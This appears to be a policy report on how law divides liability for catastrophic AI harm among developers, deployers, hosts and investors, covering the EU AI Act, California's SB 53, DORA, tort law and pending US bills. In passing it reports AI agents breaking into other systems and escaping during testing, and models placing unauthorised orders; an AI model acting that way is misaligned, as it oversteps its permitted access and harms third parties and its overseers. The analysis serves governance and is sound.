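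Fortune (2026) reports that no American law required OpenAI to disclose incidents of this kind. OpenAI said it was developing a voluntary framework for reporting them. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, replied that voluntary disclosure has its limits, and Google's silence is some evidence for his view.

A deployer's report would be most useful to the developer if it gave the model's version, the tools the model could use and the exact sequence of its actions. Reports should cover near misses too, so the biotechnology firm should send one if the model tries to place an order without permission and fails. The firm's own software might have caused the attempt, but if five other firms have reported the same thing, the developer has found a fault in the model.

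### Do deployers act too late?

Saeri and colleagues argue that deployers act too late, or on too small a scale. Their argument holds for the Hugging Face break-in and for the spread of dangerous knowledge. Once the biotechnology firm's program has explained to a customer how to make a pathogen, the firm cannot take back the explanation, even if it closes the customer's account.

Deployers often have more time to act when the danger lies in what an agent does over many steps. Each run in which Claude broke into other systems took about 10 hours or more. The AI Security Institute started its test on 25 July, noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. A deployer that watches its agents can therefore respond in time to failures that unfold at this speed, though faster models may leave less time in future.

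The usual answer to the problem of scale is to layer safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. A second layer adds less protection if it tends to fail when the first does. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse the firm's program, the developer's classifier misses one in 100 of them, and the firm's customer checks miss one in five. Ten people get past the classifier, and if the two failures are unrelated, two of them also get past the customer checks. But the 10 who fool the classifier are probably the most skilled, and if they can all fake a laboratory licence as well, the customer checks stop none of them.

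The four developers that hired Irregular had this problem on a larger scale. They compete and train their models separately, but they all depended on the same small contractor, so its mistakes exposed them all. Hospitals that hire the same consultant to install their agents would be in the same position.

If the firm relies on the classifier and drops its customer checks, all 10 people get through. The firm does better with a safeguard that works even if the classifier fails completely, such as denying the program access to the ordering system. For a small firm with nobody to watch an agent overnight, the cheapest safeguard of this kind may be to switch the agent off when the staff go home.

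## What does the law require of deployers?

The EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI place duties about catastrophic harm almost entirely on the developer. Neither would require the biotechnology firm in the hypothetical case to switch its agent off at night or check whether a customer's laboratory exists. The duties that European law does place on deployers mostly concern other kinds of harm.

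The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), written for legislators in May, helps to explain why. It contrasts software that scores job applicants or patients, which has already hurt people, with frontier models, whose dangers it calls "speculative and remote" for now but possibly catastrophic. Regulating the users of scoring software makes sense because an employer or a hospital decides whom to score and what to do with the result. Such rules don't cover the biotechnology firm's program, because it scores nobody.

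### What Europe requires of developers

The AI Act regulates models and systems separately. Claude is a model, and the firm's planning program is a system built on it. Whoever puts either one on the European market under its own name is its "provider", so Anthropic would be the provider of the model and the firm would be the provider of the system. The laboratories that use the program in their work would be the deployers.

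*Article 55* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act places the heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models, could seriously affect public health, safety or society, and could spread through the companies that build on those models. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add other models.

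These providers must test their models, including by attacking them, and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of it becoming clear that it will.

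A provider may argue that its model is less capable than its training suggests, but it cannot avoid the rules for models with systemic risk by pointing to its safeguards. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) takes the view that a model with safeguards still poses the underlying risk. That seems right, because customers can sometimes remove safeguards cheaply. Releasing the model as open source doesn't avoid the rules either, because the open-source exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk.

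These duties mostly do not apply to companies that host models. Under the guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository counts as the provider. By the same reasoning, Amazon does not become the provider of Claude by selling access to it.

Developers must give documentation to companies that build products on their models, even if the companies don't request it. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses and technical specifications, how to integrate it, and what kind of data it was trained on. It is meant to help these companies understand what the model can and cannot do.

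The biotechnology firm would benefit from this, but the Commission's list does not mention the results of tests on biological weapons or a break-in during testing. Incident reports go to officials, and there is no general duty to copy them to customers. A hospital could not have relied on this list to learn about the escapes that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026.

### What Europe requires of deployers

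Most of the Act's duties on deployers apply only to high-risk systems. These are systems used for listed purposes, such as hiring, education, policing, access to essential services and the safe running of critical infrastructure, and systems that serve as safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. Classification depends on use, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen is not high-risk under the Act for that reason alone, however capable it is. The Act covers a power company that lets a model control safety equipment, but probably not a laboratory that uses one to plan experiments.

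The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and assign competent people to oversee it. They must keep any automatic logs under their control for at least six months. If they find a serious incident, such as a death, they must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities.

They must also stop using the system and report it if they have reason to think it may be dangerous when used according to the instructions. This is a strong duty because it applies before anyone is hurt. But it fits accidents better than misuse, because someone trying to turn a system into a weapon is not following the instructions. A deployer that blocked such an attempt might not have to report it.

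Banks get a concession. They satisfy the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them under financial law.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 to delay them, days before they were due to start, because technical standards were late and some countries had not set up enforcement authorities. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) stresses that the delay covers the main high-risk rules but not other parts of the Act. The main dates are now as follows.

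| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models begin |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine those providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for high-risk systems with listed purposes |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk systems in regulated products |

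The delay can last longer for products already on sale. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before its deadline, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives sellers a reason to launch early. Products built on frontier models may also get a new model every few months. If the interface stays the same but the underlying model becomes far more capable, a seller could claim that the design had not changed. That would be a poor reading of the rule, but the amendment's explanation does not cover this case.

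Until then, and for uses that are not high-risk, the Act requires little of deployers. They must obey its bans and some rules on disclosing AI-generated material. They must also take steps to help staff understand AI, though under the amendments they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. A company that releases its system under a free, open-source licence may have even fewer duties, because the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts such systems from the Act unless they are high-risk or fall under those bans or disclosure rules.

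A deployer can take on more duties by accident. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system, with the testing and paperwork that involves. Under the 2026 amendments, the chatbot's original provider must then share the system's known limitations and ways of failing, and give access for testing. But the original provider owes no such help if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, which it could probably do with one sentence in its terms of use.

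Supervision is also divided between the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office supervises most products made by the same company as the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. It supervises deployers of those products only if they belong to the same corporate group as the maker. An independent bank or hospital is supervised by an authority in its own country, which may understand the deployer's business but know little about the model. If a national authority suspects a breach involving a product the AI Office supervises, it can ask the office to investigate, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

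### When a customer becomes a provider

A company that modifies a model can take on the developer's duties. The Act does not specify when this happens. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification as a sign of such a change if it used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original model.

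A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the threshold, counts as a model with systemic risk. A company that trains it further with 2 × 10^25 operations would normally become a provider, because that is more than one third of the original amount (about 1.67 × 10^25).

Customers often do not know how much computing power a developer used. If they cannot estimate it either, under the guidelines they should use a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. That is only a fifth of the true figure in this example, so a customer who modifies a model can have more duties because the developer did not disclose how much computing power it used.

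| Size of the modification | Share of original training | If the original figure is known | If it is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^23 | 1% | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| 5 × 10^24 | 10% | Not a provider | Provider |
| 2 × 10^25 | 40% | Provider | Provider |

The table applies the computing test alone. For an ordinary model, the new provider must document only its own changes. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and carry out the full set of tests and precautions. Under the computing test, a company that uses 32% as much computing power as the original training has none of these duties, while one that uses 34% has all of them.

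Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines also do not specify whether to add up the computing power used in repeated modifications. A company could make four modifications, each using 10% of the original computing power, and pass the one-third threshold in total without any single modification coming close.

It can even be unclear who modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's online service, the developer still holds the weights, and control of the weights is an important factor under the guidelines. The customer may therefore not count as the modifier.

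A company can also become a provider without modifying the model. If a developer outside Europe clearly forbids the use of its model there, and a European firm builds it into a product anyway, the guidelines treat the firm as the model's provider, with all of a provider's duties. Companies should therefore check a foreign model's licence before using it.

### Does computing power track danger?

The Commission had good reasons for its rule. A very large modification will probably change the model noticeably, in ways the original developer could not reasonably foresee. Computing power is also easier to measure than danger, and a high threshold spares thousands of small companies from paperwork meant for large ones such as Google.

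The threshold is relative because a model ten times as large takes about ten times as much computing power to train on the same examples. A fixed threshold would therefore cover a small change to a large model but not a large change to a small one.

But the rule has little to do with misuse. For a model of a given size, a third of the computing power means roughly a third as much training data. If the original model learned from 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), a modifier would need about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. All the biotechnology firm's laboratory records might come to 1 billion tokens, one five-thousandth of that, and they could still teach the model a good deal about growing viruses.

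According to research cited by Williams and colleagues, fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, so a typical modification would have to be over 30 times larger before the rule applied. Some modifications, such as a program that lets a model act on its own or a tool that connects it to laboratory equipment, need no training at all. They could count as zero under the Commission's test and still make the model much more dangerous.

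The guidelines could cover this, since they treat computing power only as an indication of whether a model has changed significantly. On that reading, a company that uses little computing power to strip out a model's safeguards might become its provider. But the Commission's own FAQ, which is all that most small companies will read, gives a narrower impression. It says that companies become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third threshold.

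Neither document is definitive, because the guidelines do not bind the courts and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently reach its threshold, and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. The test is a reasonable way to identify the next company that becomes a developer in its own right, but it is poorly suited to identifying a customer who makes a model dangerous on a small budget.

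### American state laws

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so the states have legislated first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The model in the example above, at 5 × 10^25 operations, would be classed as a systemic risk under the AI Act but fall outside the California law.

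The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. That is a much lower threshold than the million deaths in the survey by Saeri and colleagues. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

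SB 53's definition of a catastrophe covers misuse and loss of control but not the failure of shared systems. If a widely used model went down for a week and patients died because hospitals could not work without it, that would not be a catastrophe under the law, however many died.

The largest developers, with revenue above $500 million including affiliates, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, so the threat of embarrassment probably matters more than the fine.

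Deployers, hosts and investors have no duties under SB 53. A company that modifies someone else's model is covered only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. But the state must give the public a way to report incidents, and the biotechnology firm could use it if its program did something alarming, though it wouldn't be required to.

California nearly went further. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to check customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It would also have covered companies that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

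New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like California's law, places its duties on large developers. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold for harm at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage, but later amendments brought the act much closer to California's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, and a repeated violation can bring a $3 million penalty. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315, and its definitions may not match those of the other two states.

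| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Providers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers |
| Harm | Serious effects on health, safety or society | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Close to California's definition after amendment |
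| Time to report an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours |
| Duties on deployers | Mainly for high-risk uses | None | None |

Federal law could override these state laws, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. A national law that replaced the state laws would change little for deployers unless it gave them duties that the state laws do not.

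### Banks already answer for their suppliers

European financial law instead holds the customer responsible. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025, a bank that buys a technology service remains fully responsible for meeting its own legal obligations, whatever its supplier does. A model rented through the cloud would normally count as such a service.

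Under DORA a bank must keep a register of its technology contracts and consider whether it depends too heavily on one supplier. For important functions, it must have a plan for leaving and a contract that lets it inspect the supplier. It must also report major technology failures to its regulator. A bank that did all this properly would already have much of what it needed to survive a month without Claude.

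A small insurer could never usefully inspect Amazon's data centres, so DORA also lets European supervisors oversee the suppliers that matter most to the financial system. In November 2025 they named 19 such suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This oversight is the closest current law comes to a duty on hosts, though its purpose is to protect finance.

Hospitals and power companies have a looser duty under NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, which requires them to manage security risks from their suppliers. White & Case notes that amendments to NIS2 are still under negotiation.

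These rules address the failure of shared systems, the danger that SB 53 leaves out, but they do less about misuse. DORA protects a bank's own services and customers, so a bank could fully comply while its AI agent helped a criminal attack someone else. The rules show that a legislature can make thousands of ordinary companies responsible for technology they did not build, at least where regulators already inspect those companies, but nobody inspects the biotechnology firm's software in this way.

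### Three ways to regulate modification

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with companies that modify models. Governments could regulate those companies directly, make the original developers control what customers do, or rely on guidance and ordinary liability law.

Direct regulation would let officials step in when a company makes a model more dangerous, without waiting for the model's developer to act. Honest companies would also know what the law requires of them, which might include registering, testing the modified model or repairing safeguards they had damaged. Governments would learn from registration alone which companies are modifying which models.

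Regulators would struggle to check all of these companies because there are thousands of them. Many are small, and a rule that is a minor burden for Microsoft could put a start-up out of business. Williams and colleagues also worry that the safety arguments would be poor, because few people know how to make a rigorous case that a model is safe. A company may not know enough about the original model to test it well, so it could produce the required documents and still miss the danger.

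Regulating the original developers keeps the number of regulated companies small. The law could require a developer to vet customers before letting them fine-tune its models, watch for training data about weapons, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. It could also require a model to be safe enough to remain acceptable after the modifications customers are likely to make. Many developers already do some of this.

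A developer cannot predict every modification, however, and these controls hardly work once people can download the model. Developers might respond by banning useful changes or by storing customers' conversations for long periods, which would revive the dispute over data retention. A developer forbidden to train on certain data could also evade the ban by setting up a subsidiary to modify the model, unless the law applied to whoever actually controls the work.

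The third option, guidance, is the easiest to adopt because it needs no new law. It also lets governments try out a rule before making it compulsory, and courts could use it to judge whether a company had been careful. Liability law can cover dangers that nobody thought to list, but it normally applies after the harm. Victims may also struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance now and that any regulation of developers require them to plan for modifications. Governments would then watch the companies that modify models and be ready to regulate a small group of them.

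Their proposed group is better chosen than the Commission's. It would include anyone who knowingly made a significant change to a regulated model's safeguards, regardless of what the change cost, and anyone with other reasons to think a modification had created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the developer or a large jump in ability at a dangerous task. The computing power used for the modification would be another warning sign. They suggest starting with a threshold of something like 10% of the one for regulating the original models, which in Europe would be 10^24 operations, about one-seventeenth of the Commission's figure in the example. Companies in the group would have to register, then show either that their changes were harmless or that they had dealt with the danger.

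Williams and colleagues would see a stronger case for regulating modifiers if modified models caused enough harm despite the other measures. Waiting for that harm works for fraud or fake pornography, where early cases are bad but not catastrophic, but the first clear case could be a disaster if the harm is a pandemic. Harm is also hard to trace to a modification, so governments could watch for years without finding evidence. Requiring companies that knowingly alter safeguards to register seems a light enough burden to introduce before harm occurs.

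This scheme doesn't cover companies that use a model without modifying it. It may cover the biotechnology firm even if the firm does no fine-tuning, because Williams and colleagues count a program that lets a model act on its own as a modification. The developer might then have to vet the firm, but none of the listed duties would specifically require the firm to check its own customers. A government that wanted those checks would do better to copy DORA than the one-third rule, and to start with companies whose products can order biological materials or control essential equipment.

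### Investors

None of these AI laws imposes duties on investors simply for investing. The AI Act regulates providers, deployers, importers, distributors, product manufacturers and the representatives of foreign providers. Amazon has duties under the Act for its own models and products, but not for its shares in Anthropic.

California's law comes closest to covering investors because it counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. Suppose a fund controls a frontier developer with $300 million in revenue and a software company with $250 million. Their combined revenue exceeds the law's $500 million threshold, so the developer has to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, but the fund has no duty to act on the plan or read it.

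## How would courts divide liability for a catastrophe?

A company with no duties under the AI laws can still be sued. Tort law lets people sue whoever wrongfully injured them, and it covers most activities, even those no statute mentions. Suppose a customer of the biotechnology firm uses the firm's planning program to make a pathogen, and 2,000 people die. The victims' families could sue the firm, the developer or both. In the United States, tort law is made mainly by judges in each state, so the same claim might succeed in one state and fail in another.

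### Whether each company took reasonable care

Negligence means harming someone else by failing to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes this care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, so the families would not need a contract with the firm or the developer. They would have to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness led to the deaths.

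In a 1947 case about a barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. Under it, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In the earlier example, customer checks costing $200,000 a year would prevent an average of $1 million of harm, so skipping them would be negligent. But that example uses an invented probability. In a real case, a jury would have to estimate the probability after the disaster, when it would probably seem higher than it did beforehand.

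The firm couldn't excuse itself just by showing that its rivals didn't check their customers either. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. Falling below an industry standard, however, is strong evidence of negligence, so deployers that voluntarily agree on customer checks may make it easier to sue those that skip them.

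Courts also treat breaking a safety law as strong evidence of negligence. Several such laws apply to the developer, including California's SB 53, but almost none apply to the biotechnology firm. The families might therefore find it easier to prove negligence against the developer than against the firm, even if the firm had behaved worse.

### When a criminal does the damage

Both companies would blame the customer who made the pathogen. Courts call a later act like this an intervening cause, and it can free an earlier wrongdoer from liability. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to free the earlier wrongdoer only if the misuse was unforeseeable.

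A developer that has warned investors about catastrophic misuse would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. The biotechnology firm has issued no such warning, but if its terms require laboratories to hold a licence for dangerous organisms, the families could argue that the firm had foreseen the danger. It would be bad if this argument led firms to drop the requirement, though dropping it would also be evidence of carelessness.

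Foreseeability is a flexible idea, and judges sometimes use it to reject claims they consider unfair. Some have protected gun makers from claims over foreseeable shootings because they thought such claims would be bad for society or hard for courts to manage. Nuclear power is at the other extreme. Kierans and colleagues report that a nuclear operator remains liable for harm caused by outsiders if the operator failed to provide adequate security. A court could treat an AI developer like either industry.

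If the planning program places a dangerous order that nobody requested, there is no criminal to blame. The developer might still say that nobody could have predicted this particular error. Families would reply that developers have reported models taking unauthorised actions in tests, and that the firm should have required approval for orders.

### Defective products and dangerous activities

Under product liability, a company can owe compensation if its product was unsafe because of its design, a manufacturing fault or a missing warning. In many American states, the families would have to show that a reasonable alternative design, such as a model with a better classifier, would have been safer. The rules are often called strict, meaning that a company can be liable even if it took every care, but van der Merwe and colleagues say that in practice the rules mix strict liability with something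 close to negligence. They also found in 2024 that courts usually did not treat software as a product unless it came inside a physical object.

If a court treated the planning program as a product, the firm would be its maker and the model would be a component. American law generally makes a component's seller liable if the component itself is defective, or if the seller took a substantial part in fitting it into a product that became defective as a result. At the Singapore roundtable that Norhashim recorded, participants discussed whether a model is more like a component or a raw material. A steel company, which sells a raw material, is rarely responsible for a badly designed bridge. But a model, unlike steel, can answer or refuse questions about viruses, so the comparison with a component seems better.

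A substantial modification can move liability from the developer to whoever changed the model. If a firm deliberately removed the model's safeguards, the developer could argue that the model was no longer the product it had supplied. This argument is weaker if the developer sold a fine-tuning service and knew that customers sometimes damaged safeguards by accident.

Strict liability also covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a city. Courts consider how large the risk is, whether care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Training a frontier model might qualify, since few companies do it and the harm could be enormous. Using one to plan experiments probably wouldn't, because the practice is becoming common and a firm can make it safer by checking its customers. Courts rarely add activities to the list. They also seldom hold a maker strictly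 liable on this ground for a dangerous object it has already sold. That would help a developer that had released its weights more than one that still ran the model itself.

### Paying together or in shares

Under joint and several liability, victims can collect their full damages from any liable company, which can then seek contributions from the others. Under proportionate liability, each company pays only its own share. Suppose the deaths cause $1 billion in losses, and a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the criminal, 30% to the developer and 20% to the firm. The criminal has no money and the firm is worth $50 million.

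| | Share of fault | Proportionate liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 50% | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| Developer | 30% | Pays $300 million | Pays whatever the others cannot |
| Firm | 20% | Owes $200 million, pays $50 million | Pays up to $50 million |
| Victims receive | | $350 million | $1 billion |

The firm can lose no more than it has under either rule, so the choice mainly affects the developer. Joint liability gives the developer a reason to avoid careless deployers, because it may have to pay for their mistakes. Many American states mix the two rules. California, for example, applies joint liability to economic losses such as lost earnings, but makes each defendant pay only its own share for pain and grief.

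### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make whoever could have prevented an accident at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider," pay for it. That party then has a reason to prevent the next one.

For misuse, the cheapest cost avoider depends on the precaution. Suppose 400 firms sell laboratory software built on the same model, and each would have to spend $200,000 a year to recognise dangerous biological questions, or $80 million in total. If the developer could screen all their questions for $10 million, it would be the cheapest cost avoider for that precaution. But each firm already invoices its customers, so it can confirm for a few dollars that a laboratory exists, while the developer would first have to find out who the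 customers are. Each company is therefore the cheapest cost avoider for a different precaution, and making only one of them pay would leave the other with little reason to do its part.

If a developer loses control of a model during its own tests, liability would probably fall on the developer, since no deployer is involved. Once a deployed model can order materials, the deployer can often prevent harm more cheaply than the developer by withholding a password. However, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff added in a 1972 article that the party who pays should be able to compare the costs of an accident with the costs of avoiding it, and act on the result. Hospitals that connected Claude to their records before Anthropic disclosed its break-ins could not make that comparison properly.

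In an outage, each hospital can usually protect its own patients at the lowest cost, because only it can keep a manual procedure ready. But the host or developer can see when a thousand hospitals have chosen the same backup supplier, which a single hospital cannot, so it should have to plan for all of them switching to that supplier at once.

When nobody can tell who could avoid the harm at the lowest cost, Calabresi suggested placing the loss on whoever can most easily pay or persuade that party to act. This points to the developer, which already has contracts with deployers and can require them to check their customers as a condition of access. A small deployer is much less likely to persuade the developer to retrain a model. For this to work, the developer must be able to find out whether the deployer is really doing the checks, and be able to pay if a disaster happens anyway.

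### Europe's new rules on defective products

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates the European Union's product liability law for goods and software placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Member states must put it into effect through national law. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but need not prove that anyone was careless.

The directive defines software as a product, which settles an old argument. The biotechnology firm would be the manufacturer of its planning program, and the developer could be liable as the maker of a defective component. A model that the program reaches over the internet is probably a component too, because the directive treats a connected digital service as a component if the product can't perform one of its functions without it. The host's service might be a component for the same reason.

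If a manufacturer is outside Europe, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A distributor can become liable if it fails to identify a responsible company within a month of a request. A hospital that only uses a finished AI product is none of these, so a patient would have to sue it under other law. A bank that develops its own tool around a model can count as a manufacturer, even if only its staff use the tool. The directive does not make investors liable for owning shares.

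Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes a manufacturer as well. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee and also increases the danger. This could cover a change that uses far less computing power than the Commission's one-third test requires. The modifier has a defence if the defect was in a part the modification did not affect. According to DataGuidance, an AI system's continuous learning can also amount to a substantial modification.

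People can claim compensation under the directive for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for work, and for the loss of personal data such as family photographs. Companies cannot claim for their own losses. If an AI-assisted attack on a power grid killed patients and stopped a thousand factories, the patients' families might have a claim, but the companies that own the factories would not. Employees also cannot claim for lost income alone if a failed AI service closes their employer for a week.

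A criminal's involvement does not reduce what a liable company owes the victim, and several liable companies can each owe the full amount. The companies can then sue one another for contributions. Victims' families would still have to show that the model was less safe than people were entitled to expect. A model that readily explained how to make a pathogen would probably fall short of that standard, but one that a skilled attacker needed several weeks to fool might not.

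If the science is too complicated for victims to prove their case, the court must presume a defect, or its link to the damage, where that is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. However, this covers only evidence the company has, so a company with zero data retention may have no conversations to disclose.

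The development risk defence leaves a more serious gap for unprecedented harms. It lets a company escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Some countries may withhold this defence. Where it applies, a developer that still controls its model after launch also has to consider scientific knowledge gained while it keeps that control.

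The directive excludes free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business. If the biotechnology firm built such a model into its paid program, the firm would still be liable for the model's defects, so it should test the model.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue careless providers and some users of AI under national law. It would have let courts presume that a defendant's carelessness caused an AI system's harmful output. The European Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025 because it saw little prospect of agreement. A patient suing a hospital for using AI carelessly must therefore rely on national rules, which differ across the EU.

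### American bills that would move liability

U.S. federal and state legislators have proposed very different ways to divide liability. In Congress, the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would let victims sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings and dangerous defects. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss the deployer from a case under the Act on request, as long as the developer was in court and able to pay.

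This bill would favour the biotechnology firm, because failing to check customers is neither a modification nor intentional misuse, and fine-tuning that the developer authorised is not a substantial modification. The families could still try an ordinary negligence claim under state law, because the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

But if the developer were insolvent, the firm could take its place and be liable for everything the developer owed. A catastrophe might easily bankrupt a developer, so the small firm would be most exposed when the claims were largest. The bill is also unclear about how liability is divided when both companies are at fault. They can be jointly and severally liable, but only for the "portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which sounds more like proportionate liability.

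The *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), also before the U.S. Congress, would protect developers from claims over errors that occur when a licensed professional uses AI to serve a client. The developer would have to publish the model's instructions, explain its limits and update those documents when it found a serious new way for the model to fail, and it would lose the protection if it had been reckless. If the developer were protected, the obvious person to sue would be the doctor or lawyer who relied on a bad answer. The bill probably would not cover the pathogen case, since most researchers planning experiments are not licensed professionals serving clients.

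Illinois legislators have considered limiting AI developers' liability for catastrophes. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) covers "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from certain weapons or from autonomous conduct that would be criminal if a person did it. A frontier developer that had published a safety plan and a report on the model, and had followed the plan before release, would not be liable unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements could also help a developer qualify for this protection.

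Under SB 3444, families could sue a merely careless developer if a pathogen killed 99 people and injured nobody else, but not if it killed 100. The biotechnology firm would get no protection because it had never trained a frontier model, so it might be the only party the families of the 2,000 dead could sue. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill, while Anthropic backed an alternative with a public safety plan, incident reporting and liability for harm to children. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

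The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (SB 3590, 2026) takes the opposite approach. It would make developers liable for defective designs and missing warnings, and would treat deployers like developers if they made a major change to the product or intentionally misused it. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a narrower federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy. Anyone who knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage could be liable, and so could a developer that knew an agent could hack but failed to add reasonable safeguards. The federal bill divides the duties most sensibly of these proposals, since each company answers for its own choices, but it would not help the families in the pathogen case, which involved no hacking.

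| Proposal | Developer | Deployer | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Liable for careless design and defects | Liable after substantial modification or intentional misuse, or if the developer cannot answer for the harm | In Senate committee since September 2025 |
| RISE Act | Protected when a professional uses its product, if it meets the conditions | The professional remains exposed | No action after introduction in June 2025 |
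| Illinois SB 3444 | Protected from claims over critical harms, if it meets the conditions | No protection | Sent back to a Senate committee in May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3590 | Liable for defects and missing warnings | Liable after major change or intentional misuse | In a Senate subcommittee in February 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Liable for failing to add safeguards against hacking | Liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly hacks | Announced in October 2026 |

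BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) lists no vote on that bill, and AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) shows no co-sponsors for the RISE Act. The federal bills expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass first, and supporters would then have to reintroduce them. The Illinois legislature's term ends the same month.

California's governor signed SB 813, a law on independent verification of AI, on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025) describes a legal presumption that could protect developers of certified models. But it seems to summarize an earlier draft, since it uses a different name for the verifying bodies than the signed law does. It is therefore poor evidence that the final law includes the presumption.

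Politicians also disagree about whether states should decide liability. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws on developers' liability (Bloomberg Government, *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws*, 2026). The law firm Proskauer says the plan would limit state penalties for developers when other people use their models unlawfully. A Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed making it easier for outsiders to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

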